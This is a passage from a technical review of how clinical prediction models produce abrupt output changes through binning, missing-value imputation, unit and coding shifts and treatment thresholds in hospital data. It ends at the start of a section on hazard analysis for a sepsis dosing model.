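Binning replaces a measurement with the range it falls into, and it causes both errors at once. If the bins for creatinine are below 2.0 mg/dL, from 2.0 to just under 3.5, and 3.5 or more, readings of 3.49 and 3.51 fall into different bins, while 3.51 and 9.0 fall into the same one. The decision trees in the previous section did the same thing, but a developer could replace them with another model. If the data contain only the bins, no later model can recover the readings.

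Software often uses one-hot encoding, which gives each bin its own yes-or-no column. A reading of 3.49 becomes (0, 1, 0) and 3.51 becomes (0, 0, 1). These two codes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and so are the codes for 0.8 and 9.0. The encoding therefore discards both the order of the bins and the exact readings.

The statistical case against binning is strongest when there are only two bins. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, report that splitting a bell-shaped variable at its median keeps 65% of the statistical efficiency, which is equivalent to discarding about a third of the patients. For an exponentially distributed variable, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones, the split keeps 48%.

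Royston and colleagues illustrated the loss with data from a drug trial in primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The data covered 207 patients, of whom 105 died. A model that kept age and bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails) continuous explained 61% of the variation in survival. Splitting them at the median lowered this to 47%, and splitting them at the cut-points that best fit the data lowered it to 49%. All three figures are slightly too high because the researchers assessed the models on the same patients they used to fit them.

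The best-fitting cut-points were also unstable. Royston and colleagues divided the patients into random halves 50 times and searched each half for the best age for dividing "young" from "old". In 41 of the 50 runs, the best cut-point was near 52 in one half and near 65 in the other, so a 60-year-old would count as old in one and young in the other. Binning also changed the apparent effect of the drug, because the analysis had to correct for a slight difference in bilirubin between the treatment groups at the start. When bilirubin was split at its median, the estimated death rate on the drug was 76% of the rate on placebo, a result compatible with no effect. When bilirubin was kept continuous, the estimate was 61%, and the confidence interval excluded the possibility of no effect.

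Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, tested models on patients who had played no part in fitting them. They developed models of hip fracture risk with samples from the records of 980,465 women in England, then assessed the models on 61,563 women in Scotland. Their main measure was the c-index, the proportion of usable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. With 2,000 fractures in each development sample, the Scottish results were:

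| Treatment of continuous inputs | c-index |
|---|---|
| All continuous, linear | 0.888 |
| Age in five-year bands | 0.885 |
| All in fifths | 0.875 |
| Age in ten-year bands | 0.874 |
| All in thirds | 0.839 |
| All split at the median | 0.786 |
| All split at the best-fitting point | 0.772 |

Using two groups lowers the c-index by about 0.1, but using five-year age bands hardly lowers it. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) likewise accept that four or five groups can lose little information, but they object that a cut-point makes people just either side of it look very different. This can happen even when the c-index is good. With five-year bands, a woman's predicted risk can still jump on a birthday, but few pairs of patients are close enough in age for the jump to reverse their order of predicted risk, so the c-index hardly changes.

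Bins remain common in clinical models. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020. In 67 of them, researchers sorted at least one continuous measurement into categories, and in 40 of those 67 they used only two categories.

### When a value is missing

Most models need a number in every field, so software must fill in a value where a measurement is missing. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows the effects of different fill-in values by fitting a generalised additive model (GAM), which sums one curve per input variable, so people can plot and inspect each curve. Its GAM builds the curves from small decision trees, so a curve can change abruptly.

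In a dataset of pneumonia patients, 91% had no recorded heart rate, and the software had entered zero for them. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, probably because staff wrote down only abnormal values. The model therefore learned that a heart rate of zero was safe and subtracted 0.04 from the risk score. It had no data between 38 and 125, so it carried over the higher risk from the abnormal rates on either side and added 0.22 for rates in that range.

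That does no harm as long as staff keep leaving normal heart rates blank. If they start entering them, a healthy rate of 80 raises a patient's score by 0.26 compared with a blank. If the score is in log-odds, as is usual for such a model, that would raise a 10% risk to 12.6% with no change in the patient. Chen and colleagues repaired the model by lowering the curve between 38 and 125 to the level it had learned for zero.

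Filling gaps with the average is more dangerous, because the average looks like a real measurement. The second dataset came from intensive care and included the P/F ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A low ratio means the lungs are failing. Doctors often skipped the test when a patient seemed to be breathing well, so 60% of patients had no value, and the software gave them the average of the rest, 323.6. The model's risk curve dipped sharply at that number. A patient with a measured ratio of 323.6 had impaired lungs, but the model assigned them the low risk of the untested majority.

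Some assumed numbers show why the model can't do better. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 600 have no measurement and a 5% risk, while four have a measured ratio of about 323.6 and a 20% risk. The average risk at that value is (600 × 5% + 4 × 20%)/604, or 5.1%. A model that predicts this average is almost exactly right for the 600 but underestimates the risk of the other four by a factor of about four. Chen and colleagues note that editing the curve doesn't help, because both groups have the same input value. They recommend giving missing values a code that no patient can have, such as −1.

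They also automated the search for such dips. Their program compares the slope of the curve on either side of each bin, uses an outlier-detection algorithm to flag about the most extreme 5% of bins, and checks whether a flagged bin contains the variable's average. Among 13 continuous variables in the intensive care data, it found four suspicious averages, some of which were hard to see on a chart.

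More sophisticated methods predict each missing value from the patient's other results. Chen and colleagues tried two, one based on random forests and one based on the most similar patients. Both tended to give unmeasured patients low P/F ratios. This made genuinely low ratios look safer, and it affected a much wider range of values than the single dip at the average. Both methods also added many small spikes to the curve for urea, a waste product that the kidneys clear.

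The size of this error is uncertain. Chen and colleagues assume that the missing ratios were close to 1,000. A healthy person breathing room air has an arterial oxygen pressure of about 100 mmHg, and dividing that by 0.21, the fraction of oxygen in air, gives a ratio of about 475. The imputed values may therefore have been closer to the true ratios than Chen and colleagues suggest. The dip at 323.6 doesn't depend on their assumption about the missing ratios.

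Filling in a missing value can create a jump even when the filled-in value is the best possible guess. Suppose an outcome equals $x^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and some values of $x$ are missing by chance. The best guess for a missing $x$ is 0. A patient with a measured value of 0.01 has an outcome of 0.0001, but patients whose missing value was replaced with 0 have an average outcome of 1. The best predictor must therefore be close to 0 for inputs just above or below 0, but about 1 at 0.

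*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) proves a general version for software that replaces each missing value with its expected value given the patient's other data. The proof assumes that complete records occur throughout the range of inputs. If the best function for complete records is no longer the best after the missing values are filled in, then no continuous function of the filled-in data is the best. This problem does not arise for a linear relationship when values go missing by chance, because the average of a linear function equals its value at the average input.

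A missing-value indicator avoids the forced jump by adding an input $m$ that equals 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it isn't. The measured patient is now at (0.01, 0) and the unmeasured ones are at (0, 1), about one unit away, so a continuous model can give them different outputs without a steep change.

But an indicator records only that a value is missing, not why. In the intensive care data, a missing P/F ratio suggested good lungs. Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez (2024), in *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, describe the opposite case, in which missing laboratory tests suggest severe illness because emergency staff rush COVID-19 patients to intensive care before anyone can run the tests. A model trained on both kinds of patient would treat them alike unless some other input showed why the test was missing.

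An indicator also makes a model sensitive to hospital routine. In their supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that if a hospital adds a test to a standard set of orders, patients' risk scores may rise although nobody is sicker. The benefit of adding an indicator can also be small. *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (2019) compares ways of preparing intensive care data to predict deaths. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. Encoding inputs by percentile gave an AUROC of 0.828 without an indicator and 0.830 with one, a difference within the reported margin of error. Interpolating between measurements gave 0.852.

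### Units, assays and codes

Mixing units can cause both errors. A weight of 68 kg is about 150 pounds, so a database that mixes the two units can record the same patient as either 68 or 150. It can also record 150 for someone who weighs 150 kg. A check for impossible values won't catch the mistake, because both numbers are plausible adult weights, and a drug dose based on reading 150 pounds as 150 kg could be more than double what it should be.

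A more extreme mistake can also go unnoticed if the model caps its response. A healthy creatinine of 90 micromoles per litre is about 1.0 mg/dL. If the software passes on the 90 without converting it, a linear model that adds 0.5 log-odds per mg/dL predicts almost certain death, and someone will investigate. The earlier step model treats 90 like any other reading above 3.5 and predicts an ordinary-looking risk of 19.8% instead of 11.9%.

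Changing a laboratory test, or assay, can have the same effect as changing a unit. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Finlayson and colleagues describe how older troponin assays were rarely positive except during heart attacks, whereas newer, more sensitive ones are positive in many other conditions. Suppose the old assay detects levels down to 30 ng/L and the new one detects levels down to 3 ng/L. A patient whose level stays at 10 ng/L changes from negative to positive when the laboratory switches assays. A model trained on the old results would treat this patient as probably having a heart attack.

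Encoding a measurement as the percentage change from each patient's baseline can cancel some differences between assays. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* describes researchers who did this to pool studies with different assays for parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium. If one assay always reads twice as high as another, a fall from 60 to 30 becomes a fall from 120 to 60, and both are −50%. If it always reads 20 units too high, the fall is from 80 to 50, or −37.5%, so percentage change doesn't correct a fixed offset. It also gives a fall from 60 to 30 the same value as a fall from 600 to 300.

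When US hospitals replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, according to a study of over 18 million adults cited by Finlayson and colleagues. If a model has one column per old code and ignores codes it doesn't recognise, a patient whose diabetes is recorded with a new code looks the same to it as a patient without diabetes.

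*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured the harm from a similar change. In 2008 a Boston hospital replaced its intensive care record system, and the item code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. A model with one input per code no longer received heart rates through the input it had been trained on, so patients with rates of 60 and 160 could look identical to it. Nestor and colleagues predicted death from the first 24 hours of data in 21,877 stays, retraining each model every year on all earlier years and testing it on the next.

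They then had experts sort the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical groups in common units, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one. The last two models listed are neural networks for time series.

| Model | Raw codes | Clinical groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
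| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most models that used the raw codes recovered slowly, even after retraining on data from the new system. Grouping codes automatically by their written descriptions helped only some models. Expert grouping worked best, but this result comes from one hospital and one software change, and another hospital would need its own groups. The experts also deliberately combined glucose measurements from finger pricks, serum and whole blood into one input, which would hide any clinically important difference between them.

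Newer models for tables can still be sensitive to encoding. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) covers seven versions of TabPFN and TabICL, pretrained networks that make predictions for a new table without further training. On the Anneal dataset, one-hot encoding lowered the macro F1 score, which counts rare and common classes equally, by 0.07 to 0.09. Replacing each category with its average outcome lowered the score by 0.11 to 0.16. Numbering the categories or rescaling the columns made almost no difference. The average-outcome encoding can merge categories that have the same average, but one-hot encoding keeps all categories distinct, so merging can't explain its poor result. These scores measure predictive performance on a single dataset and don't show whether similar cases got different outputs.

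### Scaling, clipping and images

Developers usually rescale each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Some databases store missing values as numbers such as −9, as Sáez and colleagues mention, and these codes can distort both statistics if developers don't notice them. Suppose real potassium readings average 4.0 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.5, but 10% of the entries are −9. The calculated average falls to 2.7 and the standard deviation rises to 3.9. A dangerous rise from 4.0 to 6.0, which should equal four standard deviations, becomes only about half of one. Unless training compensates with a larger weight, the model will barely respond.

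Rescaling each patient's results separately can give patients with different levels the same input. Creatinine readings of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do readings of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. The rescaled values preserve the trend, but a model can't use them to distinguish healthy kidneys from failing ones.

Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the limit for creatinine is 5 mg/dL, then 5.1 and 12 become the same input. The clipped value never jumps and never changes faster than the original, so clipping can only improve the results of a stability test. But the model can't respond to further deterioration in a value that is already beyond the limit.

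Images go through the same kinds of steps. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. An intensity window maps part of this scale onto the range from black to white, and values outside it become pure black or pure white. With a window from 0 to 80, as for a brain scan, fresh blood at about 60 appears at 75% of full brightness and brain tissue at about 35 appears at 44%. With a window from −160 to 240, they appear at 55% and 49%. The model therefore receives the same blood at a different brightness, and the contrast with brain tissue shrinks from 31 percentage points to 6. The narrow window makes blood easier to see, but it turns everything above 80, including bone and calcium deposits, the same white.

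Resizing an image can erase a small abnormality or make it appear and disappear with slight shifts in position. Suppose software shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 to 256 pixels a side, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. A bright spot of four pixels, 100 brightness units above its surroundings, lies within one block. If the software averages the block, the spot is only 6.25 units brighter than its surroundings and may disappear into the noise. If the software keeps only one pixel from each block, the spot either survives at full brightness or vanishes. Moving the patient by the width of one original pixel can then determine whether the spot survives, and a continuous network may turn that difference into a large change in its output.

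Images can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. Finlayson and colleagues cite a test of a commercial melanoma-detection network in which researchers photographed the same skin lesions before and after marking the skin with a surgical pen. The network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly classed as harmless, differed by up to 40% depending on whether the skin was marked.

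### When bins and indicators are the better choice

A doctor can read a scoring table with five age bands at the bedside and check the sum by hand, which is harder with a curve. Collins and colleagues' results suggest that a model can use narrow bands without losing much accuracy. Royston and colleagues accept that treatment decisions often need categories, but they would keep the measurements continuous and divide only the final score into risk groups, so there is one set of thresholds to examine instead of one for every input.

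Some recent work tries to make thresholds both readable and smooth. Deng, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators*, used a computer search to build short equations from medical data. The search could include gates of the form

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the threshold, in clinical units, and $a$ sets the steepness. The gate rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of about $4.4/a$. For creatinine, $a = 10$ spreads the change over 0.44 mg/dL, close to the ordinary variation between two tests. With $a = 200$ it takes place within 0.022 mg/dL, which is a steep region in all but name.

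Four of the 13 thresholds the search found were within 10% of a guideline value, and seven were within 20%. One equation, for example, placed thresholds at a systolic blood pressure of 126 mmHg and a fasting glucose of 98 mg/dL. The other six were further off, and Deng and colleagues interpret them as tending towards extreme risk or early warning. They also chose an illustrative equation for each of two intensive care databases. In one equation, no threshold had any practical effect, because smooth terms fitted the data well enough. The other had six working gates, including one at 18.6 breaths a minute. Their tests of high-risk classification used labels derived from cut-offs on a score, so the tests don't show that a patient's actual danger changes at the thresholds.

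A missing-value indicator can also preserve something a doctor knew. Chen and colleagues found that other variables predicted almost perfectly whether sodium and urea were missing, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99. For instance, sodium was less likely to be missing when bilirubin had been measured, because the blood panels that include bilirubin also include sodium. Urea was more often missing when a patient's temperature was normal, perhaps because doctors saw less need for a blood test. Filling those gaps without marking them would make it harder for a model to use the doctors' judgement.

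Bins are also accurate when treatment itself comes in bands, as drug doses based on kidney function often do. A bin edge placed at a treatment cutoff then matches a real change in care, so patients' outcomes may change there too.

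## How do models learn jumps from medical practice?

A model can learn a jump even if all its inputs are accurate and the disease grows more dangerous gradually. Deaths in its training data depend on treatment as well as illness, and doctors often start treatment at a round number. Lengerich and colleagues attribute many abrupt changes in hospital risk curves to these treatment thresholds. They also describe a more dangerous pattern, in which sicker patients look safer because they received better care.

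### How treatment changes a smooth risk curve

Suppose that the risk of death without treatment is 4% at a creatinine of 1 mg/dL and rises by 4 percentage points with each further mg/dL, while the risk with treatment is 10% at every creatinine level. (Lengerich and colleagues also use a flat treated curve, as a deliberate simplification.) The two risks are equal at 2.5 mg/dL, so treatment is worth starting there and does more harm than good below that level. Suppose, however, that hospitals don't start treatment until 3.5 mg/dL.

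The death rate in the records is a mixture. With $u(x)$ for the untreated risk at creatinine $x$, $w(x)$ for the treated risk and $q(x)$ for the share of patients who get treatment, the observed risk is

$$r(x) = (1-q(x))\,u(x) + q(x)\,w(x)$$

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Observed, strict adherence | Observed, loose adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
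| 3.0 | 12% | 10% | 12% | 11.5% |
| 3.49 | 14% | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 3.51 | 14% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 4.0 | 16% | 10% | 10% | 11.5% |
| 4.5 | 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under strict adherence, doctors treat only patients above the threshold of 3.5. The observed curve follows the untreated curve up to 14%, drops to 10% at the threshold and stays level from there. Treatment would lower the risk for patients between 2.5 and 3.5, by up to 4 percentage points just below the threshold. Under loose adherence, doctors also consider other factors, and in this example the share of patients they treat grows steadily from zero at 2.5 to everyone at 4.5. The observed curve then rises smoothly to 12% at 3.5 and falls back to 10%, with no jump.

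If the treated and untreated curves are continuous, the jump at a threshold $c$ is the change in the share treated multiplied by the effect of treatment at that level:

$$\big[q(c^+) - q(c^-)\big] \times \big[w(c) - u(c)\big]$$

A threshold at 2.5 would therefore leave a bend in the curve but no jump, because treatment makes no difference there. A threshold at 1.5 would make the curve jump from 6% to 10%, because patients would get treatment too early. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases, combining strict or loose adherence with four kinds of treatment benefit. All the oddities in the resulting curves were jumps or reversals of direction.

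### Searching a model for jumps and reversals

Lengerich and colleagues fit GAMs built from boosted trees. These GAMs were about as accurate as neural networks and ordinary boosted trees. The researchers then ran two automatic searches on each variable's curve.

The first search looks for jumps. At each threshold $c_j$ in the stepped curve $f$, the program builds an alternative curve $\tilde f$ that replaces the step with a straight line from the previous threshold to the next one. It then compares how probable the patients' actual outcomes $Y$ are under the two curves:

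$$T = \log P(Y \mid f) - \log P(Y \mid \tilde f)$$

Suppose 20 of 100 patients with a creatinine of 3.4 died, and 10 of 100 patients with a creatinine of 3.6 died. The stepped curve predicts death rates of 20% and 10%, while a line in log-odds from 3.3 to 3.7 predicts 17% and 12%. $T$ is 0.51, so the observed deaths are only 1.7 times as probable under the step as under the line. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same death rates, $T$ would be 5.1 and the ratio about 165. The strength of the evidence for an apparent jump therefore depends on how many patients lie close to the threshold.

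The published derivation ends with a shortcut that adds up changes in log-odds, but the result doesn't equal $T$. In the example, the shortcut gives 4.1 instead of 0.51 if deaths count as +1 and survivors as −1. A stepped curve also has an advantage if the test uses the patients it was fitted to, because it can follow chance variation more closely than a line can. Lengerich and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by refitting the model to 100 random resamples of the patients.

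The second search looks for reversals. With $y_j$ for the height of the curve at $c_j$, the program calculates the slope around each threshold (the printed formula has a misplaced subscript, corrected here):

$$s_j = \frac{y_{j+1} - y_{j-1}}{c_{j+1} - c_{j-1}}$$

The program discards slopes of zero and looks for places where the remaining slopes change sign. On the loose-adherence curve, the sign changes from plus to minus at 3.5. The program reports only peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a measurement. Creatinine in the pneumonia data has a valley at 1 mg/dL and a peak at 3.5. A curve that rises and then levels off has no negative slope, so this search misses it.

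### What the hospital data show

The pneumonia data come from 78 hospitals in 23 US states and cover July 1987 to December 1988. They contain 46 variables, recorded in the first 48 hours of each stay. The other three datasets are successive versions of MIMIC, a public collection of records from one Boston hospital's intensive care units. After restricting them to comparable patients and variables, Lengerich and colleagues had 24,509 hospitalisations from MIMIC-II, 27,349 from MIMIC-III and 76,540 from MIMIC-IV. Each curve shows how risk varies with one measurement after adjusting for the others.

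| Measurement | Pneumonia patients | Intensive care patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | Risk rises quickly from 30 to 40, then stays level to 80 | In MIMIC-II, risk rises quickly from 20 to 35, then stays level to 100; the rise is much smaller in later data |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Risk rises abruptly below 80 | Not reported |
| Age (years) | Not reported | Abrupt rises at 50, 55 and 60 fade over time; a rise at 80 remains in all three versions |
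| Sodium (mEq/L) | Not reported | Risk falls beyond 150 in all three versions |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk peaks near 3.5 and is lower above 5 | In MIMIC-IV, risk is highest between 3 and 5, then falls sharply |

Blood urea nitrogen is a measure of the urea in the blood. In the pneumonia data, its risk curve was more abrupt for men than for women, whose risk rose continuously as the level increased from 30 to 50. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors followed a threshold more strictly for men.

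Sodium shows the clearest reversal. Healthy levels are 135 to 145, and a higher level usually means a patient is short of water. But patients above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, patients received more water and electrolytes once their sodium reached about 150. The rise in continuous dialysis at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL, mentioned earlier, suggests a similar explanation for creatinine. The creatinine reversal grew stronger between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, and Lengerich and colleagues suggest that giving the same care to more patients with moderate levels might reduce deaths.

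The exact cut-points are uncertain. Lengerich and colleagues describe urea risk in the pneumonia data as levelling off at 40 in one place and at 35 in another. For creatinine in the same data, they mention both 3.5 and 5, while their code repository, AdaptInfer's *Death by Round Numbers* (2022), marks sharp bends at 3 and 5. These descriptions can all be accurate, because a hump has a beginning, a top and an end. But if 3, 3.5, 5 and 6 all count as round numbers, a bend in the curve will usually fall near one by chance.

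### How an accurate model can withhold care

A model trained on such records predicts how likely a patient is to die given the care that similar patients usually receive. A hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know the risk without that care. In the strict-adherence example, an accurate model would predict 14% for a patient at 3.49 and 10% for a patient at 4.5. If the hospital gave priority to patients with higher predicted risk, the patient at 4.5 could lose the treatment that lowers their risk from 18% to 10%.

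Researchers ran into this problem in the mid-1990s, when a US project tested several kinds of machine learning on pneumonia patients. The aim was to admit those at high risk to hospital and treat the rest at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, one program learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

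Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma error, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They assumed the networks had learned the same error, and had no way to find out what similar errors those networks contained.

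Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data two decades later and fitted a GAM that also included some pairs of variables. Of the 14,199 patients, 10.9% had died. The model again learned that asthma lowers risk, and learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. In Lengerich and colleagues' later analysis, the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with a history of chest pain. A 20% cut in the odds turns an average risk of 10.9% into 8.9%. If a hospital admitted patients whose predicted risk was above 10%, it could therefore send home a patient with asthma whom it would have admitted without that diagnosis. Testing the model on past records would not reveal the mistake, because asthmatic patients in those records survived more often. Developers can delete or reverse the asthma term by hand, as a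 later section explains.

Even monitoring a model's AUROC after deployment can fail to reveal that the model is harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to use less radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer. It reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, no longer receive it and die even sooner. The model had predicted short survival for these patients, so its AUROC stays good or improves.

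The asthma error would probably have the opposite effect on accuracy. Patients whom the model called low-risk would go home and die more often than it predicted, so its AUROC would fall. AUROC can also fall when patients benefit. If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients it previously left untreated, and the treatment works, fewer of them die and the AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the same change in AUROC can indicate benefit or harm, assuming that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. Telling which requires knowing who was treated before and whether the new policy favours patients with good or bad predicted outcomes. They also show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, acting on the model has not changed outcomes.

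### Doctors and round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues' explanation depends on doctors changing their care at particular numbers. In *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors do this even when no guideline tells them to. They suspected left-digit bias, the tendency to judge a number by its first digit, which makes a patient of 80 seem much older than one of 79. They compared heart attack patients admitted in the two weeks before and after their 80th birthday, using 2006–2012 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

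The share of patients who had bypass surgery fell from 7.0% before the 80th birthday to 5.3% after it. The researchers found no such drop around the birthdays from 77 to 79 or from 81 to 83. Mortality within 30 days, adjusted for differences between the groups, was 17.7% before the birthday and 19.8% after. A model trained on these records could learn an abrupt rise in risk at 80, although the body doesn't change abruptly that day.

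The drop in surgery can't account for the whole rise in deaths. Per 1,000 patients, 17 fewer had the operation and 21 more died, so even if every missed operation had caused a death, four deaths would remain unexplained. Bypass surgery also carries short-term risks. Doctors may have reduced other care too, or part of the difference may be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 37 extra deaths per 1,000. The later group was also 14% larger (5,036 patients against 4,426), which is too large a difference to be chance, so the groups may differ in some way the records don't show, although their recorded characteristics were similar.

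Studies of other treatments give mixed results. Luo, Ozed-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, found that 50.3% of 79-year-olds with early-stage pancreatic cancer received chemotherapy, compared with 45.1% of 80-year-olds. One statistical method estimated a clear drop of 4.7 percentage points at 80, but a method with fewer assumptions couldn't exclude chance (p = 0.09). More 80-year-olds than 79-year-olds refused chemotherapy (18% against 14%), so patients' choices may explain some of the difference. Median survival was about 12 months at both ages, but care could still have changed at 80, because the whole group's survival changes little if only one patient in 20 loses a treatment.

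Shurtz (2022), in *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, found no left-digit bias among Israeli primary care doctors in ordinary visits. But when the doctors saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care, they ordered more basic tests for those who had just reached an age ending in zero. So crossing a round number can lead to more care as well as less.

Doctors class newborns under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight. In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, Almond, Doyle and colleagues report that US babies just under this threshold were less likely to die within a year than those just over it. Hospital costs were about $4,000 higher just under the threshold, compared with an average of $40,000 just over it, so they concluded that the lighter babies got more care. Løken reports lower mortality and better school results among children in Chile and Norway who received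 extra care because of such a cutoff, in *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement*.

The US result may be partly or wholly an artefact of how staff record weights. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011) showed in *Saving Babies?* that leaving out babies right next to the threshold greatly changes the estimate. The explanation in a related working paper, with Waddell as corresponding author, is that recorded weights pile up at multiples of 100 grams, and the babies at those weights differ from their neighbours in ways that affect survival. If those babies are at higher risk, babies just below any multiple of 100 grams will seem to do better, even if doctors treat them no differently. The working paper's estimate of the true effect is roughly zero, but researchers disagree about how much of the US effect disappears when they leave out the babies nearest the threshold.

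### Other explanations for the curves

Rounding could also affect hospital data. If staff measured blood pressure by hand and rounded to the nearest ten, patients recorded at exactly 80 may differ from those recorded at 78 or 82. Treatment doesn't easily explain the blood pressure curve either. If effective treatment starts below 80, risk should drop there, but it rises. Starting treatment too early could raise risk, but that seems unlikely at a pressure this dangerously low. The rise may just reflect patients whose circulation is failing. Medical practice is a better explanation for the persistent rise in risk at age 80, because doctors may withdraw care at that age instead of starting it.

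For creatinine, treatment is only one possible cause of the reversal. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* covers 1,600 patients, all of whom received dialysis. Of those below the median creatinine of 4 mg/dL, 44.9% died within 30 days, compared with 21.9% of those above it. *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury* reports a similar pattern among patients who all received continuous dialysis. The odds of dying in hospital were 44% lower for those who started it with a creatinine above 3 mg/dL. Because every patient in both groups received dialysis, treatment alone can't explain why higher creatinine went with better survival.

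Muscle produces creatinine, so a frail patient who has lost muscle may have a low level even when their kidneys are failing. Excess fluid in the body also dilutes creatinine. Some patients with very high levels may have lived with kidney failure for years and been less acutely ill on admission. But these studies don't rule out a treatment effect. Doctors who start dialysis at a low creatinine usually have another urgent reason, such as fluid in the lungs, and that reason may explain the extra deaths. The increase in dialysis in MIMIC-IV supports Lengerich and colleagues' account, but it only partly matches the risk curve, because dialysis use rises at 3 mg/dL, where the range of highest risk begins. The APACHE II and SOFA thresholds at 3.5 mg/dL aren't criteria for starting treatment.

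Some jumps may be noise. Caruana and colleagues saw small rises in pneumonia risk at ages 67 and 86, neither a round number. They suggest that retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first. Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but the estimates become less certain at that age, so the second rise could also be an artefact of the model. In a later pneumonia model, described in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), the predicted chance of death rises by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87. Caruana and colleagues propose retraining on different samples of patients to see whether such a rise persists.

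Noise also complicates the comparison over time. MIMIC-IV has about three times as many hospitalisations as MIMIC-II, and a larger sample tends to give smoother curves. Some of the abrupt rises at 50, 55 and 60 may have faded because the sample grew, not because care improved. The growing reversal in creatinine is harder to explain this way, but all three versions come from one hospital, and a change in its practice or mix of patients could have produced the reversal.

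Lengerich and colleagues' evidence comes from past records, and they acknowledge that proving a causal link will take prospective studies in a variety of medical settings. Randomised trials have already compared earlier and later starts to dialysis in patients with acute kidney injury. In AKIKI (2016), IDEAL-ICU (2018) and STARRT-AKI (2020), starting earlier did not reduce deaths. Those results are evidence against the idea that starting dialysis at lower creatinine levels would save lives, but they don't show whether other care, such as closer monitoring, would help.

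## When does an abrupt change in output become a safety hazard?

A jump in a model's output causes harm only if someone acts on it. The danger depends on what the action does, how fast it takes effect and whether anyone can correct it in time. A team led from the University of York used safety engineering methods to assess these risks in a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. On past patient records, the original model recommended a dangerously large dose change for 35% of patients.

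### Hazard analysis and safety cases

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm if nobody controls it. In a hazard analysis, a team lists a system's hazards, traces their causes and decides how to block them. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, adapted a method from the chemical industry, where engineers follow a substance through a plant and ask at each point what could go wrong. In the hospital version, two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant followed the flow of information from the patient's records to the drug pump. At each step they considered the same prompts: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect.

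One analysis of vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, found six hazards. A patient could get no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a late dose or a sudden change of dose. A sudden change involves two consecutive doses, each of which might be acceptable on its own.

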